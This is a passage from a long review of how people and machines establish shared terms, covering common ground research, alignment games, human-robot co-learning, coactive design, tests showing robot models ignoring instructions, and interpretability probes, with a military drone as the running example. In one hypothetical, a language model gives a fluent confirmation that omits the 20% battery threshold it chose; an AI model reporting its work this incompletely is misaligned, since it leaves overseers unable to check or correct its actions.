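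A human-machine team would also have to find time for the lessons. Even the grandmasters, who rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players, had to study each puzzle at length to get about half of the new ones right. Schut and colleagues think other learners may need other methods, such as trying their own moves and seeing how AlphaZero responds. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and proposes that a language model do the teaching, keeping track of what the user knows and misunderstands and choosing its explanations accordingly. Adapting explanations this way could help ordinary users learn more concepts, but it could also leave them confident and wrong, so someone has to test what they learned.

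For a team, the most relevant test is whether people can predict what the machine will do next. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes an experiment that tests this. Participants watch demonstrations that show, for example, how strongly a robot avoids mud, and then predict its route through a new environment. A control group only makes predictions, a second group also explains them, and a third works with erroneous examples. All three groups see the same demonstrations, so the experiment can compare teaching methods but can't measure how much any of them improves on no teaching.

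## The case for working out shared terms during the work

Designing a language, training a network on human concepts and teaching people a machine's concepts all happen before the job begins. Some researchers think such preparation can never be enough, because a word's meaning depends on the task and on who is doing it. They propose that people and machines agree on terms as they work, much as colleagues do.

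### Why a fixed vocabulary stays incomplete

Suppose the commander tells the drone to stay "near" a convoy. Lynn, Latiff and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Common Ground for Training and Operations*, point out that what counts as near depends on whether a drone carries a long-range or a short-range sensor. One kilometre is near for a camera that can read number plates from two kilometres away, but not for a chemical detector that works at fifty metres. A designer could define "near" as "within range of the sensor in use", but the right distance also depends on the drone's purpose. People on the road should be able to see a drone that is there to deter an ambush, but not one that is there to film the road secretly. The definition would need another clause to cover this, and the next mission may require one more.

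Even careful designers can't avoid this problem, because a complete vocabulary would need an entry for every combination of task, situation and partner, and new combinations keep arising. Lynn and colleagues add that several concepts may fit the same scene equally well, and conclude that teammates need some way to negotiate which one applies. For example, three trucks parked beside a well could be queuing for water or starting an attack, and more precise coordinates won't settle which description the team should act on.

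The argument is strongest for words like "near", "clear of" and "suspicious", and much weaker for the names of fixed things, since a term like "command post" may serve a base for years. The argument is compatible with formal ontologies, and Lynn and colleagues propose one themselves, with concepts that adjust to context. But it implies that designers can't finish an ontology before the work starts.

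### Common ground and conceptual pacts

The theory behind this view comes from research on conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and take each other to share. Partners add to it by grounding, which means establishing that they have understood each other. (This is a different idea from symbol grounding.)

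In one of Clark and Brennan's recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after Alan confirms. On Clark and Brennan's account, when Alan finished his sentence he had presented his question but not yet succeeded in asking it. A contribution is complete when the partner also accepts it, by giving evidence of having understood. Until then, Barbara might not have noticed that Alan was speaking, might have noticed without catching the words, or might have heard the words without knowing what he meant, and each failure needs a different repair.

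People usually look for positive evidence that they have been understood rather than assuming that silence means success. An "uh huh" counts as evidence, and so do continued attention and a next remark that fits the previous one. But a program can transmit "understood" in reply to any order it can parse, even if it has misinterpreted the order. The commander learns more if the drone's software plots the intended route on a map before takeoff, which shows how the planner has interpreted "stay clear of the village".

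Partners never understand each other perfectly, so they need a point at which to stop checking. According to Clark and Brennan, they aim for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion is stricter when exact details matter. In calls to British directory enquiries, for example, customers repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. Partners can also disagree about the criterion, as when a father keeps testing whether his five-year-old has understood an instruction long after the child is satisfied.

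Partners also try to keep their joint effort low, so it often makes sense to say something imperfect and let the other person help. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied pairs who had to identify figures for each other. One speaker described an abstract figure as a person ice skating with two arms, in a questioning tone that invited correction. More planning might not have improved the description, because the speaker didn't know how the partner saw the figure. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's model, the two people repair, expand or replace a phrase until both accept it.

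By this standard, designing a vocabulary in advance seems inefficient, because the designers have to write every definition, including those that no team will ever need. But many teams can benefit from the work put into one standard ontology, whereas each pair that settles its terms in conversation has to do that work itself.

Once partners settle on a phrase for something, they tend to keep using it. Brennan and Clark proposed in 1996 that the partners have made a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement about how to refer to and think of the thing. If a commander and a pilot start calling a ruined mill "the tooth", they are agreeing to treat it as a landmark. If they called it "the shelter" instead, they would be more likely to think about who might be inside.

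In one of Brennan and Clark's studies, partners in a conversation came to use the same terms for an object, but people in different conversations chose the same terms only about 10% of the time. An engineer who copied one team's term for an object could therefore expect another team to choose it about one time in ten. Partners also tend to drop the terms they agreed on when their goals or the information they need change, and researchers still disagree about how closely these pacts depend on the particular partner.

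### Machines that settled terms among themselves

From the 1990s, long before language models could hold a conversation, the computer scientist Luc Steels explored similar ideas through language games between robots and between software agents. In a simple version, one agent names an object for another. If the first agent has no word for the object, it invents one, and the other agent stores it. Each agent then favours words that have worked and gradually drops those that haven't. After many rounds, the whole population uses the same words, though nobody designed them.

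In ontology negotiation, each agent starts with a different ontology. Sidney Bailin and Walt Truszkowski proposed it in the early 2000s for software that searched scientific archives. An agent could ask for clarification of an unfamiliar term and add it to its own ontology. Before HATCL, Van Diggelen worked on the same problem with agents that exchanged definitions only when they needed them, which avoided merging the ontologies in full.

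Software agents can play thousands of rounds in the time a commander takes to type one correction, so a method for human-machine teams has to find disagreements over terms in a few exchanges.

### Alignment Games

In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026) propose a way to work out shared terms with generative AI during a task. Their main example is a request to make a science-camp poster more visually appealing for a five-year-old. An AI system responds with bright colours and cartoons. That fits the request, but so does what the person wanted, which was bold shapes and so little text that a child could take in the poster from across the room.

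The person may now say that the poster is "too childish", but the fault could lie in the colours, lettering, pictures, amount of text or the whole idea of what such a poster is. A prompt like "make it less childish" might correct one of these, miss the real problem, or spoil something that was already right. Subramonyam and colleagues want the person and the machine to work on the interpretation instead of guessing at changes to the poster.

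They call an interpretation of this kind a situated conceptual frame and write it as

F = (A, 𝒱, v, R, C, O, W, CF).

A is the set of attributes a person is considering, 𝒱 contains the possible values of each attribute, and v gives the preferred values. The table explains the other parts and gives examples of how two people's frames could differ.

| Part of the frame | For the poster | A possible difference |
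|---|---|---|
| Attributes (A) | Colour, lettering, pictures, amount of text | Only one person is thinking about the amount of text |
| Values (𝒱 and v) | Bright or muted colours | One prefers bright, the other muted |
| Relations (R) | Larger letters need more space | One enlarges the letters and leaves the spacing alone |
| Constraints (C) | Pictures must be scientifically accurate | One would accept a smiling atom |
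| Optimisation criteria (O) | Make it more playful | The other is trying to make it simpler |
| Weights (W) | Readability matters more than novelty | The other has the opposite priority |
| Conceptual fields (CF) | A children's museum display | The other has a birthday invitation in mind |

The framework therefore has seven kinds of divergence. Telling them apart matters because a correction of the wrong kind can keep failing. Suppose the commander wants the drone to stay far enough from the village that nobody hears it, but the planner represents only horizontal distance. The drone passes 200 metres away and people complain about the noise. The commander asks for 400 metres, then 600, and each detour uses more battery. The commander is adjusting the value for distance, but the planner has no attribute for noise. If the commander could add noise to the frame, the planner might find that flying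 higher on the original route solves the problem.

Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish three places where a collaborator can step in. The first is the situation, which the person can add to by saying that the poster will hang in a school hallway. The second is the process of interpretation. Asking the designer to imagine a child seeing the poster from across that hallway may lead the designer to think of a letter size without being given one. The third is the frame itself, which the person can edit directly by saying that readability counts more than novelty. Direct edits are quick if the person already knows what is wrong. Otherwise, it may be better to start with an example or a comparison of two versions, because it helps locate the disagreement.

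An alignment game is a series of such moves. Something suggests a mismatch, one side makes a move, and the other accepts it, rejects it or offers an alternative. Both sides then update their frames and check whether the problem has gone. The game ends when the remaining difference doesn't matter for the task, or when they give up. As in Clark and Brennan's criterion, the frames need only be similar enough for the task. A designer and a client can agree on a poster despite having very different ideas of childhood, but a small disagreement about a safety rule can ruin a mission.

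So far the framework rests on theory and the analysis of existing systems. Two of the authors spent more than 200 hours developing it in joint discussions, and all three then used it to reinterpret problems that users had reported with three earlier tools. One tool wrote quiz questions from textbook passages, and the AI sometimes had difficulty identifying what to focus on. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that the system may have treated frequently mentioned names as important, while the teacher cared about causes. If so, the teacher could remove the attribute for names and give more weight to the one for causes. This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge not knowing whether such a mismatch caused the problem, and they haven't tested the method with users.

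They also say that the frame an AI system displays need not reflect its internal processing. Correcting a concept in a concept bottleneck model changes the inputs to the decision by construction, but editing a displayed frame isn't guaranteed to. A user might raise the weight of readability and get another crowded poster, so developers would have to test whether each kind of edit changes the output as intended.

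### Naming patterns of teamwork as they emerge

Teams also develop habits that nobody planned, and a shared name could help them repeat the good ones. Emma van Zoelen studied such habits at Delft University of Technology and TNO in a simulated rescue, where a person and a robot free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks.

Van Zoelen's thesis *Human-Machine Co-Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot learned by trial and error while people worked beside it with no way to discuss tactics. The researchers classified 21 participants: eight showed no sign of adapting to the robot, six learned to balance acting with waiting for it to act, and seven guided it by standing on large rocks until it picked the rocks up or broke them. The robots in this last group seemed to learn the matching tactics sooner, although the researchers ran no statistical test of the difference. Useful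 patterns can thus emerge without shared words, but the pairs often failed to keep them up, and van Zoelen suspected that the lack of communication was one reason.

Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) proposed an ontology of collaboration patterns as a remedy in *Ontology-Based Reflective Communication for Shared Human-AI Recognition of Emergent Collaboration Patterns*. In one pattern, the person clears the small rocks and then waits while the robot clears the large ones. The person records this pattern by dragging blocks into two areas on a screen. One describes the situation, a pile with both large and small rocks, and the other lists who does what, in order. The robot's software can then apply the pattern when a similar pile turns up.

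Someone has to write the plays in Kasmier's ontology beforehand, whereas here the team records patterns it has already noticed in its own work. General concepts such as task, actor, object and location must still be defined in advance and stay fixed, so the team can add or revise only the particular patterns. HATCL similarly fixes the message types and leaves the agreements to the team. Both designs suggest that a team needs some fixed terms in order to negotiate the rest.

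Van Zoelen and colleagues first tested the blocks by asking ten students to describe the patterns in 14 short clips of earlier rescues. The descriptions mostly made sense and at least partly matched the researchers' own. But the students left out every case in which the person had to wait for the robot, though they often recorded the robot waiting for the person. Some described the two partners separately and left out the coordination between them. Students also had trouble expressing that the person was directing the robot, and they wanted to say what triggered an action or followed from it, which the blocks couldn't express. The language therefore had gaps in the area it was designed for. Because the students were watching other people's teamwork, the test couldn't show whether the patterns helped anyone.

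Van Zoelen's later experiment tested this during the task. Teams with the ontology improved more over time than teams without it, but the advantage did not hold in more complex situations. People rated the collaboration much more highly when they had the ontology. They also used it to direct the robot, and lost the mutual adaptation seen in the other teams. Van Zoelen concludes that people don't easily accept machines as partners. A commander might not mind, since directing the drone is the commander's job. But the experiment shows that if only one side proposes terms, that side can end up using the ontology to give orders instead of to reach agreement.

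Better understanding may also fail to improve results. In *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, Van Zoelen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues tested interaction sequences designed to help a person and a robot learn from each other on a similar rescue task. The sequences improved people's knowledge and their understanding of the robot, but not the team's performance.

### When agreed terms go stale

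Suppose the commander and the drone have agreed that it must not fly above the village. Two weeks later the villagers have left, and an enemy unit has moved into their houses. The agreement now protects the enemy from observation, but it is still in the log, its terms are still well defined, and a reasoner would detect no error. HATCL has a message for cancelling the agreement, but somebody first has to realise that it no longer serves its purpose.

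In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem grows when AI agents work from stored documents over weeks or months, because the goals and plans persist while their significance changes. An agent can retrieve a plan perfectly without being able to tell whether the team still supports it. They therefore distinguish a document from its current status. A goal may be current or historical, and some members may accept it while others oppose it. This status can change, so the team has to judge it again whenever someone is about to rely on the document.

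They describe the process as a cycle in which a team builds a shared understanding, acts on it, drifts apart and rebuilds it. Drift can be harmless or even useful, because people with different expertise should notice different things. Rebuilding matters most at what Lindley and colleagues call consequential moments, when someone is about to act on a document whose status is unclear and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. Handing over a task is a typical example.

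In one of the three cases that informed the framework, a small scientific team kept its notes, definitions and specifications in a shared repository that both people and agents could read. Before an analysis, an agent asked structured questions one at a time and the team discussed the answers. Three people gave three different answers to one question, which revealed a disagreement before anyone had written code that depended on it. These sessions gave the team a common language, but much of the discussion was never added to the agent's instructions. When work passed to someone else, they often received the code without the reasons for it.

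A machine learning research team relied on regular meetings instead. Between meetings, members could think they were pursuing the same objective but interpret its priorities differently, and often nobody noticed until the next meeting. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

In the remaining case, Lindley and colleagues studied their own shared repository, which they called the Assembly. They had made their goals explicit so that agents could consult them first, but the goals often stayed the same while the team's thinking changed in meetings. The repository also held transcripts of all 186 meetings, so much material that it was hard to know what an agent was taking into account.

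Lindley and colleagues describe these cases as illustrations. The first two involved four and seven people, the authors studied their own habits in the third, and nobody has yet tested whether teams that follow the framework do better. All three also concern office work, where an outdated goal does little harm beyond a wasted afternoon. Still, the cases give reason to doubt that writing everything down is enough. Lindley and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which files of background information made agents more expensive to run and did not generally make them more successful.

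### Time, transfer and audit

Negotiation takes time, which a team may not have. A swarm like the one in JSwarm replans far too often for a commander to discuss the meaning of "near" each time. Clark and Brennan argue that the effort grounding takes also depends on the medium. A nod takes almost no effort face to face, while typing "okay" takes some and may interrupt the other person.

Supporters reply that partners need to ask only when the answer is worth the delay. Let p be the chance of a misunderstanding, q the chance that a question would reveal it, L the time lost by acting on it and c the time the question takes. Asking saves time on average if

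p × q × L > c.

Suppose a question takes 20 seconds and reveals half of all misunderstandings, and each misunderstanding wastes a ten-minute flight. Asking then saves time on average when p, the probability of a misunderstanding, is above 20 / (0.5 × 600), or about 7%. Lindley's consequential moments are cases where both p and L, the loss from a misunderstanding, are high. This argument works for a surveillance flight, but it requires the machine to estimate p, and a planner that has misread an order may estimate p as very low.

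According to *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, the person usually does almost all the work of building common ground and adapts to a machine that doesn't adapt in return. Language models could take over more of this work by asking questions. But in a 2024 study that Lindley and colleagues cite, such models did less than people to check that they and their partners understood each other.

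Another objection is that a term one pair understands may mean nothing to the next. If the commander goes off duty, the replacement won't know what "the tooth" is, and a second drone may have no record of it. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that teams could save successful frames and reuse them as precedents. Van Zoelen's ontology stores patterns of action for reuse in a similar way. But saved terms can go out of date. Lindley and colleagues describe this tradeoff in a team's knowledge of who can do what. A written description is easy to inspect but may become outdated, while knowledge that people pick up through interaction stays closer to practice but is hard for newcomers to see. Vocabulary involves the same tradeoff, so teams that frequently change members have more reason to write their terms down than a pair that always works together.

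Auditing is harder still. Suppose the commander and the drone's software agree during a flight that "the village" means only the inhabited houses. The drone then flies over a barn on the outskirts where a family is sheltering. An investigator who finds "do not fly above the village" in the log can't tell whether the drone broke the rule without knowing what "the village" meant at the time. Small changes to a term's meaning can also weaken a prohibition without anyone deciding to lift it, since each change may look reasonable when the commander makes it.

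Lindley and colleagues recommend keeping the reasoning that people would later need to judge a decision, rather than recording every change of meaning with its time and reason. Their cases suggest that teams won't do this reliably by themselves. The Assembly, for example, kept its documents under version control but still lost the reasons behind its decisions. For a prohibition that protects people, it would be safer if a new meaning took effect only after someone with the authority to change the rule had approved it in writing. This would make the term slower to adapt, but a team could still negotiate the meaning of "near the convoy" while requiring approval to change what "the village" means.

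## The case against a common ontology

The proposals so far differ on where a team should get its shared terms, but they all rest on the assumption that it needs some. Sceptics question this assumption in two ways. Some researchers on teamwork argue that partners can coordinate well while each keeps its own picture of the task. Others argue that nobody needs to design a vocabulary, because language models can now turn ordinary requests into plans, code or robot movements. The first argument could hold even if the second fails, since people worked with dogs long before language models existed.

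### Coordination without matching concepts

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) begins with the ways partners depend on each other. Sometimes one partner can't do a job alone, as when a robot isn't strong enough to lift something. At other times help is optional but useful, such as a warning to watch your step. Designers can support both kinds of help by giving the team three properties.

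| Property | Meaning | For the surveillance drone |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Partners can see what matters about each other's state and the task | The display shows the planned route and remaining flight time |
| Predictability | Partners can rely on each other's actions when planning their own | The drone always climbs before it turns for home |
| Directability | Partners can influence what the other does | The commander can stop the drone or drag its route aside |

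The drone's software doesn't need a concept of a village for any of this. In coactive design, the three properties belong to the interface between the partners, and the partners' internal models can be completely different.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. Their robot couldn't recognise a hose, so the operator dragged a virtual hose onto the real one in the sensor data. The planning software used the virtual hose's position to work out where the robot should step. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose visibly slid off the real one, and the operator dragged it back. This happened 34 times during the five hose runs.

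The team also learned how much a person needs to be able to interrupt. At first they recorded a successful grasp as a script and replayed it. This often failed because the robot couldn't check its grip and the operator had no chance to. Next they played the script one step at a time, but if a step went wrong, the operator could only abort and record a new script. The final version let the operator change, repeat or skip any step. In the competition, the operator ran 50 scripts during the hose task and intervened in half of them. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered each time.

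The team won with 52 points out of 60, 13 more than the runner-up. The winners may simply have had a better walking algorithm, though, since a competition doesn't control for such differences. The marker also gave the robot the information it needed about the hose, namely its position and orientation. In effect, the operator used the marker to supply a small piece of shared meaning by hand. The example is therefore good evidence that a team can manage without a full common ontology, but the partners still needed some way to refer to the same object.

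This kind of control fails when events move faster than the person. The competition imposed a network delay of at least half a second, so the operator could do little to help the robot balance, and it fell 12 times. A drone raises the same problem. Suppose it flies at 15 metres per second, the commander takes four seconds to notice that it is heading for the village, and the command takes another half second to arrive. Before it responds, the drone travels

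15 × (4 + 0.5) = 67.5 metres.

That is acceptable if the map shows the route a minute ahead. But a commander who checks twenty drones in turn, for five seconds each, sees each one only once every 100 seconds, and in that time it flies 1.5 kilometres. These drones need a rule set in advance, and somebody has to specify where it applies.

### Team cognition as interaction

The theory of interactive team cognition, developed by the psychologist Nancy Cooke and her colleagues, also puts less weight on what each member knows. Researchers traditionally studied a team's thinking through its members' knowledge and how it was distributed among them. *Team Cognition as Interaction* instead treats team cognition as an activity that takes place in the members' interactions, so researchers have to measure it at the level of the team. Two drone crews that give identical answers to a quiz about altitude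 limits may still perform very differently if one crew's navigator passes on each limit before the pilot asks and the other's waits for the question.

*Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review, describes an experiment in which three-member teams flew a simulated drone, some with a software agent in one of the roles. The agent used ACT-R, a model of human cognition much older than today's language models. Teams with the agent performed as well as teams of human novices but volunteered less information, and volunteering information is a mark of effective teams in this task. Giving the agent more vocabulary wouldn't by itself make it pass on information sooner.

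Even so, an agent can't volunteer useful information without some model of what its partner needs. Supporters of shared mental models would say this is the kind of knowledge they want teams to share. The theory therefore gives designers a reason to study communication as well as knowledge, but it doesn't show that teams can work without common concepts.

### Cooperation without consensus

Groups of people can also work together without agreeing on what they are working on. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) studied the early decades of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted specimens as evidence for theories about evolution and habitats. Amateur collectors wanted to preserve Californian nature, many trappers wanted money, and they never had to settle these differences.

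Star and Griesemer explain this partly through boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise. A coyote skin could be merchandise to a trapper and evidence to Grinnell. A map could be a boundary object for a drone team. The commander sees a village and the planner represents the same area as a block of grid cells, but the commander can still give an order by drawing a line around the area.

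But the museum also depended on strict standards. Collectors had to record each animal's habitat and time of capture in a standard notebook format, because a specimen without a label was scientifically worthless. Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success to standard methods as well as boundary objects. The standards fixed a few terms that everyone had to use and left the theory open, much as a small ontology does.

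### How far the comparison with human teams goes

Another objection is that the terms in a common ontology come from human teams and don't fit machines. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) raises this objection to "trust" and "autonomy". People who trust a teammate make themselves vulnerable, and they usually trust someone who is vulnerable too, but a machine has nothing to lose. Engineers who define trust as reliability therefore leave out part of the word's ordinary meaning. "Obligation" has the same problem in HATCL, since a drone that violates a work agreement suffers nothing.

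The paper also cites an experiment by Walliser and colleagues, in which people sent as many task-related messages to an autonomous agent as to a human partner, but acknowledged only the human's messages. People working with machines may therefore omit some of the signals that human teams rely on. All this is a good reason to define terms for machines separately, but it doesn't follow that teams need no definitions. One remedy the paper considers is to qualify the human terms, as in "semi-autonomous".

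Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that people think of themselves as handlers of opaque AI systems, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A handler can't inspect a dog's reasoning but learns to notice when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that this familiarity matters more than transparency, so handlers should be present while developers train an AI system and should try to make it fail. Wood acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since networked machines can all make the same mistake at once and their errors come from causes such as bad training data instead of fear.

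Familiarity also goes out of date. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that a model update, a new system prompt or access to another tool can change how an AI agent behaves, sometimes without its users' knowledge. A dog doesn't change overnight in this way, but a handler who has worked with a drone for a year may need to start again after an update. A written list of what each order should do would at least show what to retest.

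*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teaming, partly supports the sceptics. It finds that teams work better when they exploit the differences between people and AI instead of copying human teamwork, but also when their interaction strengthens a shared awareness of the situation.

### From a plain request to a movement

A newer argument against a common ontology is based on ordinary language. If a machine accepts plain English, its users don't have to learn a notation, and its designers don't have to anticipate every term. But the machine may still use a vocabulary internally that users don't see, so it helps to trace a request from the user's words to the machine's movement.

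SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues at Google published in 2022, gave a robot a list of skills, each with a short description. A language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a separate model estimated the robot's chance of completing it from its current position. The robot chose the skill with the highest product:

score = usefulness for the request × chance of success now

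Suppose somebody has spilled a drink. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for success, because no sponge is within reach, for a product of 0.06. "Find a sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9, for a product of 0.27, so the robot does that first. The system then adds this step to the plan and scores all the skills again.

In Code as Policies, another Google project from 2022, the language model writes a short program instead. The program calls functions that engineers have written, for example to locate an object or move an arm. It can also contain loops and numbers, so the model can turn a vague word like "faster" into a specific speed.

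Both systems let users speak freely, but engineers still had to define the skills or functions. These form a hidden vocabulary, which can cause the same errors as any other. If a function called "distance to village" measures from the village centre, a program that keeps the drone 200 metres away may send it over the outer houses.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) removes this layer too. It is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In π0.5, for example, one part of the network processes the images and words, and another refines random numbers into a short sequence of movements. Nobody has to list the skills or define "pick up", so VLAs are the best test of whether ordinary language alone is enough.

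### Whether the words control the robot

In October 2026, Jiang, Cao and colleagues reported such a test in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. With the usual instructions, all four completed at least 98% of a set of simulated tasks that involved moving an object. The researchers then kept each scene the same but asked for a different object, which was also visible and within reach.

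| Model and setting | Completed the task with the requested object | Completed it with the old object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 3.3% | 90.8% |

A likely reason is that robot training data often pairs a scene with only one task, so a network can learn what to do from the picture alone. Earlier results fit this explanation. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model still reached for the salad dressing when the instruction was a string of random letters. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of a set of household tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

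The models do use language in some tasks. In another set of tasks, where the same scene could call for several actions, Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, and the success rate fell from about 97% to between 4% and 12%. More training data from such tasks might therefore make robots follow instructions better.

Corrections are a harder test because they specify how to do a task. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) collected 390 failed attempts by three general-purpose VLAs controlling a simulated robot arm. Another AI model watched each failure and wrote a correction. Retries with the correction succeeded in 12.8% of cases, compared with 28.2% for retries without one.

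That comparison is a little unfair, because the retries used a new random seed while the corrected attempts kept the one that had led to failure. A fairer comparison is with corrections that the researchers deliberately reversed, for example by swapping left and right. These also kept the old seed and rescued 11.8%, so the content of the correction made almost no difference.

Park and colleagues then retrained VLAs on instructions that described each part of a movement. This raised how often the robots moved in the direction a correction specified from 53% to about 84% (chance is 50%), but their success rate didn't consistently improve. The hose marker gave the operator a much more dependable way to redirect a robot, because the planning software used the marker's position directly.

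Both studies tested publicly available models, mostly in simulation, and better models may exist. The studies' results also don't apply to systems in which a language model writes a plan or a program, because a different request can produce a different program.

### What plain language leaves open

Even when the words control the machine, they may not fully specify what it should do. Suppose the commander says "Watch the road, but come home before the battery gets low". A language model writes a program that sends the drone home at 20% charge, and replies that the drone will return before the battery gets low. The reply is fluent and repeats the order correctly, but it omits the 20% threshold, which may be far too low in a headwind. The order also doesn't specify whether the drone should still come home if it is following a suspicious vehicle.

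Critics of a common ontology can reply that a capable model will usually choose sensible values, and that the commander can always ask what they are. The designers of an ontology have to choose values too, and theirs may be worse. But if the commander asks for a value, corrects it and saves it for the next crew, the team has begun to build a shared vocabulary.

Developers who connect AI agents to one another face a similar problem. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 protocols for communication between agents and their tools, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol. It distinguishes a communication layer that delivers messages, a syntactic layer that fixes their format, and a semantic layer that establishes whether both sides mean the same thing. Most of the protocols handle delivery and format well but offer little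 support for meaning. For example, an agent can receive a correctly formatted request to book a flight to Springfield, and nothing in the protocol makes it ask which Springfield. Developers must handle such cases in prompts or custom code, which makes systems harder to maintain and connect.

Yuan and colleagues want protocols to support clarification, shared context and checks that an action preserves the intended meaning. They don't propose returning to the agent languages of the 1990s. Those languages had precise semantics, but they relied on handmade ontologies and were often too brittle for open-ended use. The survey therefore supports agreed procedures for settling meanings more than it supports a large fixed vocabulary. Designers of some newer protocols are nevertheless exploring shared ontologies again.

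### Which tasks each argument covers

The argument from coordination is strongest when a person can see a mistake coming and has time to correct it, as in the hose task or with a single drone whose route appears on a map. It is much weaker for a swarm or a drone that has lost its radio link, and it weakens as AI agents make and revise longer plans by themselves. Lou and colleagues warn that a person and an agent may share an awareness of the situation even though the person has lost effective oversight.

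Plain language works well when a person can check the result quickly. A commander who asks for a route in plain English can look at it before takeoff, and loses only a few seconds if it is bad. Plain language also suits rare or one-off requests, for which designing an ontology would take longer than the job. The October 2026 results give little reason to rely on plain language for correcting a robot's movements directly, at least with the models tested.

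Neither argument covers a lasting prohibition. An order such as "Do not fly above the village" has to apply while the commander is asleep and after a new crew takes over, so somebody still has to record where the village ends and the altitude up to which the order applies.

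## Can the internal states of a learning system be translated into human terms?

The instruction "do not fly above the village" can constrain a drone steered by a neural network only after someone has found out whether the network's activity contains anything that matches "village" and whether the drone's route depends on it.

Most of the five views depend on the answer. A designed language needs an internal state that a semantic anchor can attach to. Engineers who train a network on human concepts need to know that a unit labelled "village" has only that meaning, which concept leakage makes doubtful. Teaching people a machine's concept helps little if the machine uses a different one to make decisions, and people who negotiate terms with a machine need the agreed terms to affect what it does. Sceptics depend on the answer least, because they rely on what partners can see and steer from outside.

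### Probes and concept vectors

A probe is a classifier, like the ones in Sreedharan's symbolic interface, that reads one piece of information from a network's activity. To build one for "village", researchers would run the network on thousands of labelled aerial photographs and record the activity h of one layer for each. They would then look for weights w and a threshold b such that

w · h > b

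for photographs of villages and for no others. The probe's accuracy on new photographs measures how well that layer's activity separates villages from other places. A concept vector is a direction in the same activity, like those that Schut and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero. With labelled photographs, researchers can get one by averaging the activity over those with villages and subtracting the average over those without. How far a new photograph's activity extends in this direction measures how strongly the layer represents the concept.

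The board game Othello makes a good test because researchers always know the true state of the board. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then used probes to read from the model's internal states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use a weighted sum like the one above, got more than 20% of squares wrong, while probes that were small neural networks got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of neural network probe got 26.2% wrong on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights, so most of the success came from what the model had learned.

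Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that linear probes also work very well if they classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Othello-GPT represents discs this way, so the colour that counts as "mine" changes with every move. The earlier linear probes had failed because they used the wrong human terms, black and white. A team that searched a drone's network for "north of the village" could fail in the same way if the network represents places as ahead of or behind the drone.

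The main weakness of probes is that a flexible one can work out the answer itself from information that the network never combines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. Comparing Othello-GPT with its random copy is a test of this kind. A probe for "village" would also need photographs that separate villages from things that usually accompany them, such as crossroads.

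### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only concepts that someone has labeled. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to find a network's concepts without labels, and most assumed that single units would not help.

Suppose a layer in a drone's neural network has two units but must represent three kinds of place. It can use the activity (1, 0) for a village, (−0.5, 0.87) for an industrial estate and (−0.5, −0.87) for a wood, which are directions 120 degrees apart. Each unit responds to more than one kind of place, so neither stands for a single kind, but the network can still tell them apart by direction as long as the drone sees one kind at a time. Researchers call representing more concepts than there are units "superposition".

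A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, …, d_m, usually many more than the layer has units, and describes each state of the layer as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m, with most of the a's equal to zero.

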